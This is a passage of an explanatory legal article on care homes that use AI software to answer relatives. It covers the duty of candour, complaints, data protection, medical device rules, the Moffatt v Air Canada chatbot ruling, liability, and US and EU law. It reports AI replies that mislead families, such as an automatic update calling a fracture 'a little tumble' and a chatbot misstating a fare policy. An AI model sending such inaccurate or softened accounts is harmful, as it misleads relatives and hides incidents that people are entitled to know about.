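
The automatic update therefore can't fulfil the duty. It is also false, because "a little tumble" leaves out the fracture. If the resident has capacity, the update may have gone to the wrong person. Failing to give the required notification is a criminal offence, subject to the same defence of reasonable steps and due diligence. If the relevant person declines to talk or the home can't reach them, the home must record its attempts.

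A faulty message can also be part of the incident that the home has to explain. Suppose the triage software filed the daughter's email under "visit", and the father who sounded muddled on Saturday evening turns out to need emergency treatment for sepsis. If a health care professional concludes that the delay contributed to the emergency, a true account has to include the closed email, and the home can give that account only if it kept a log. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence, though staff sometimes fear that it will count against them in court.

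The duty begins when the home becomes aware of the incident, and that moment is hard to identify when no member of staff has read the email reporting it. A court might well be unsympathetic to a home that claimed not to know about an email its own system had answered.

### Complaints and personal data

Regulation 16 requires a home to investigate every complaint it receives and to run an accessible system for identifying, recording and handling complaints. A home can acknowledge a complaint automatically, but it does not comply if an automatic reply apologises for missing cardigans and closes the conversation without anyone investigating.

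Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, describes more generally how a chatbot can receive a message that triggers a legal process and fail to send it where it should legally go. Relatives don't have to write "formal complaint" in the subject line for the duty to apply.

In January 2026, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* announced an AI tool that explains how to complain and what the Ombudsman can look at. Staff still make every decision on a complaint. A care home could sensibly divide its work the same way.

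Data protection law treats a care home as the controller of its residents' information, meaning the home decides why and how to use it. The software supplier is usually a processor, which handles the information on the home's instructions. If the software sends Joan Carter's niece an account of Jean Carter's urine infection, the home must assess the breach. Unless a risk to Jean is unlikely, the home must report the breach to the Information Commissioner, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to Jean is high, the home must also tell her.

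The home also has to assess privacy risks in advance if they are likely to be high. CQC includes this assessment among its principles. Software that reads the health records of dozens of people, many of whom have dementia, probably requires this assessment.

Separate rules cover significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Under the UK's data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The people affected must be able to contest such a decision and have a person review it, and the limits are tighter when it relies on health data. Refusing to readmit a resident from hospital is almost certainly a significant decision, unlike answering a question about parking. Triage is a less clear case, but filing a message as routine can determine whether a sick resident sees a nurse that night.

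### Where medical device law begins

When software is a medical device, its maker must meet safety and performance requirements before selling it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these requirements. On 29 July 2026, it announced guidance on how they apply in Great Britain to ambient voice technology, software that records and summarises conversations between clinicians and patients (MHRA, 2026).

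Device law doesn't cover a product if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. It does cover products intended by their makers to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention, and products that take automated action, such as placing orders, without a clinician's review. The guidance didn't change the law, and clinicians remain responsible for checking the output before anyone uses it in a patient's care.

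The guidance covers note-taking products, so it doesn't determine whether software that answers relatives is a medical device, but its reasoning is still useful. A system that drafts family updates for a nurse to check looks much like one that drafts letters for a doctor to check. Clinician review was one of the reasons the note-taking products fell outside device law, and that reason no longer applies if a home switches off the review. Sending visiting hours automatically is unlikely to make an email program a medical device, but automatic advice on whether a resident may take ibuprofen comes much closer to supporting treatment. Many residential homes also employ no nurses, so messages may be approved by an administrator, which is not clinician review.

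Triage software that sends fee queries to the office and visit requests to reception is administrative. If the maker sells triage software as a way to recognise sepsis or decide how soon a resident needs medical care, it appears to support diagnosis or treatment and probably falls under the medical device rules. The same distinction applies to alerts. Software that uses breathing and heart rate to detect deterioration probably has a medical purpose, but a mat that signals only that someone has left the bed does not. The NHS's *Social care guide* advises people who buy technology for social care to find out how the device rules apply to it. A manager should ask the supplier for the product's intended purpose in writing, and ask again when an update adds a feature.

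When a product falls outside device law, its maker doesn't have to prove its safety under those rules, so more of the checking is left to the care home.

### A tribunal's view of a chatbot's mistake

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

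After he flew, Air Canada refused his claim. It suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

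A care home probably could not avoid responsibility for a false reply by blaming its software either. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) argues that an English court would probably approach a similar dispute in the same way, using established law on negligence and misrepresentation.

*Moffatt* has little formal weight, however. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts there or in England. The case concerned a small financial loss and a plainly wrong statement, rather than an injury or an unread email. Legal 500 lists several open questions, including how much oversight of a chatbot is reasonable, how often a business should test its answers, and who is liable when another company supplied it.

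Under English consumer law, a care home may be bound by a promise it didn't authorise. Section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 says that anything a business writes to a consumer about its service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when making a decision about the service. If a husband who signed his wife's contract decides against moving her elsewhere because a reply promises hourly checks at night, he could argue that the home now has to provide them. The argument would be weaker for a daughter who isn't a party to the contract, or if the council arranged the placement. No reported English case seems to have applied the section to an AI-written reply.

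### Provider, manager, staff and supplier

The provider carries most of the responsibility. It holds the CQC registration, employs the staff, signs the contract with the supplier and is usually the data controller. It can agree that the supplier will pay for certain losses, but it can't transfer the duties it owes to residents.

Most of the 2014 Regulations apply to a "registered person", which means the registered manager as well as the provider, so CQC can take action against the manager personally. In a large group, head office may have bought the software and chosen its settings without asking her. She would then be answerable for a system she can't adjust, so she needs written authority to stop it.

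A carer isn't responsible for approving a message that the system never showed her. A nurse who approves a reply is accountable for that decision, including to her professional regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council. But a home that gives her 50 drafts to approve during a medication round has created the risk. Recording her approval beside each reply doesn't change that, especially since even doctors in an experiment missed most of the errors planted in drafts.

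Suppliers are responsible for what they promise in the contract, for the security of the data they process and, if the product is a medical device, for meeting the device rules. Some try to accept as little responsibility as possible. Mondaq's *Public Sector Due Diligence On AI Systems Needs To Improve* describes a company whose chatbot advised carers of seriously ill relatives on behalf of public bodies. The chatbot asked for the relative's name and medical conditions without a clear reason, and the company's privacy notice prominently disclaimed responsibility for the advice. The commentary doesn't name the company, so readers can't check the account, but a buyer can easily look for a similar disclaimer.

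VODG, an association of charities that support disabled people, advises providers to keep an inventory of their AI tools, make clear who in the organisation is accountable for them, monitor errors and review supplier contracts. For family messages, the contract should at least require the supplier to warn the provider before changing the model, report faults found at other homes and hand over the logs after an incident. Without those logs, the provider, manager and supplier could each blame the others for an email that nobody reviewed.

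### The United States and the European Union

American federal rules are more specific about when a nursing home must contact a family. A home certified for the public insurance programmes Medicare or Medicaid must immediately inform the resident, consult the resident's physician and notify the resident's representative, within the limits of that person's authority. It must do this after an accident that causes injury and may need a physician's intervention, a significant change in the resident's condition, a need to change treatment significantly, or a decision to transfer or discharge the resident. The rule doesn't require a person to write the notice, so an automatic message could help a home meet the deadline, provided that someone has recognised the change and the message describes it correctly.

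Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for patient communications about clinical information to say so in the message and explain how to reach a person. Skilled nursing facilities count as health facilities, but assisted living generally falls under a different licence. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills. Because it refers to "patient communications", it also may not cover a message to a patient's son.

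The bill exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed from its warning requirement. The exemption gives facilities a reason to review messages, but the bill doesn't set a standard for the review. If a nurse glances at a draft for five seconds and misses an error, the message might still qualify for the exemption and go out without a warning.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that develop AI systems to interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That would probably cover a chatbot on a care home's website and may cover a system that answers emails by itself. Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest,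 with an exemption if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A private message about a resident's supper is not such a publication, so neither that duty nor its exemption would normally apply.
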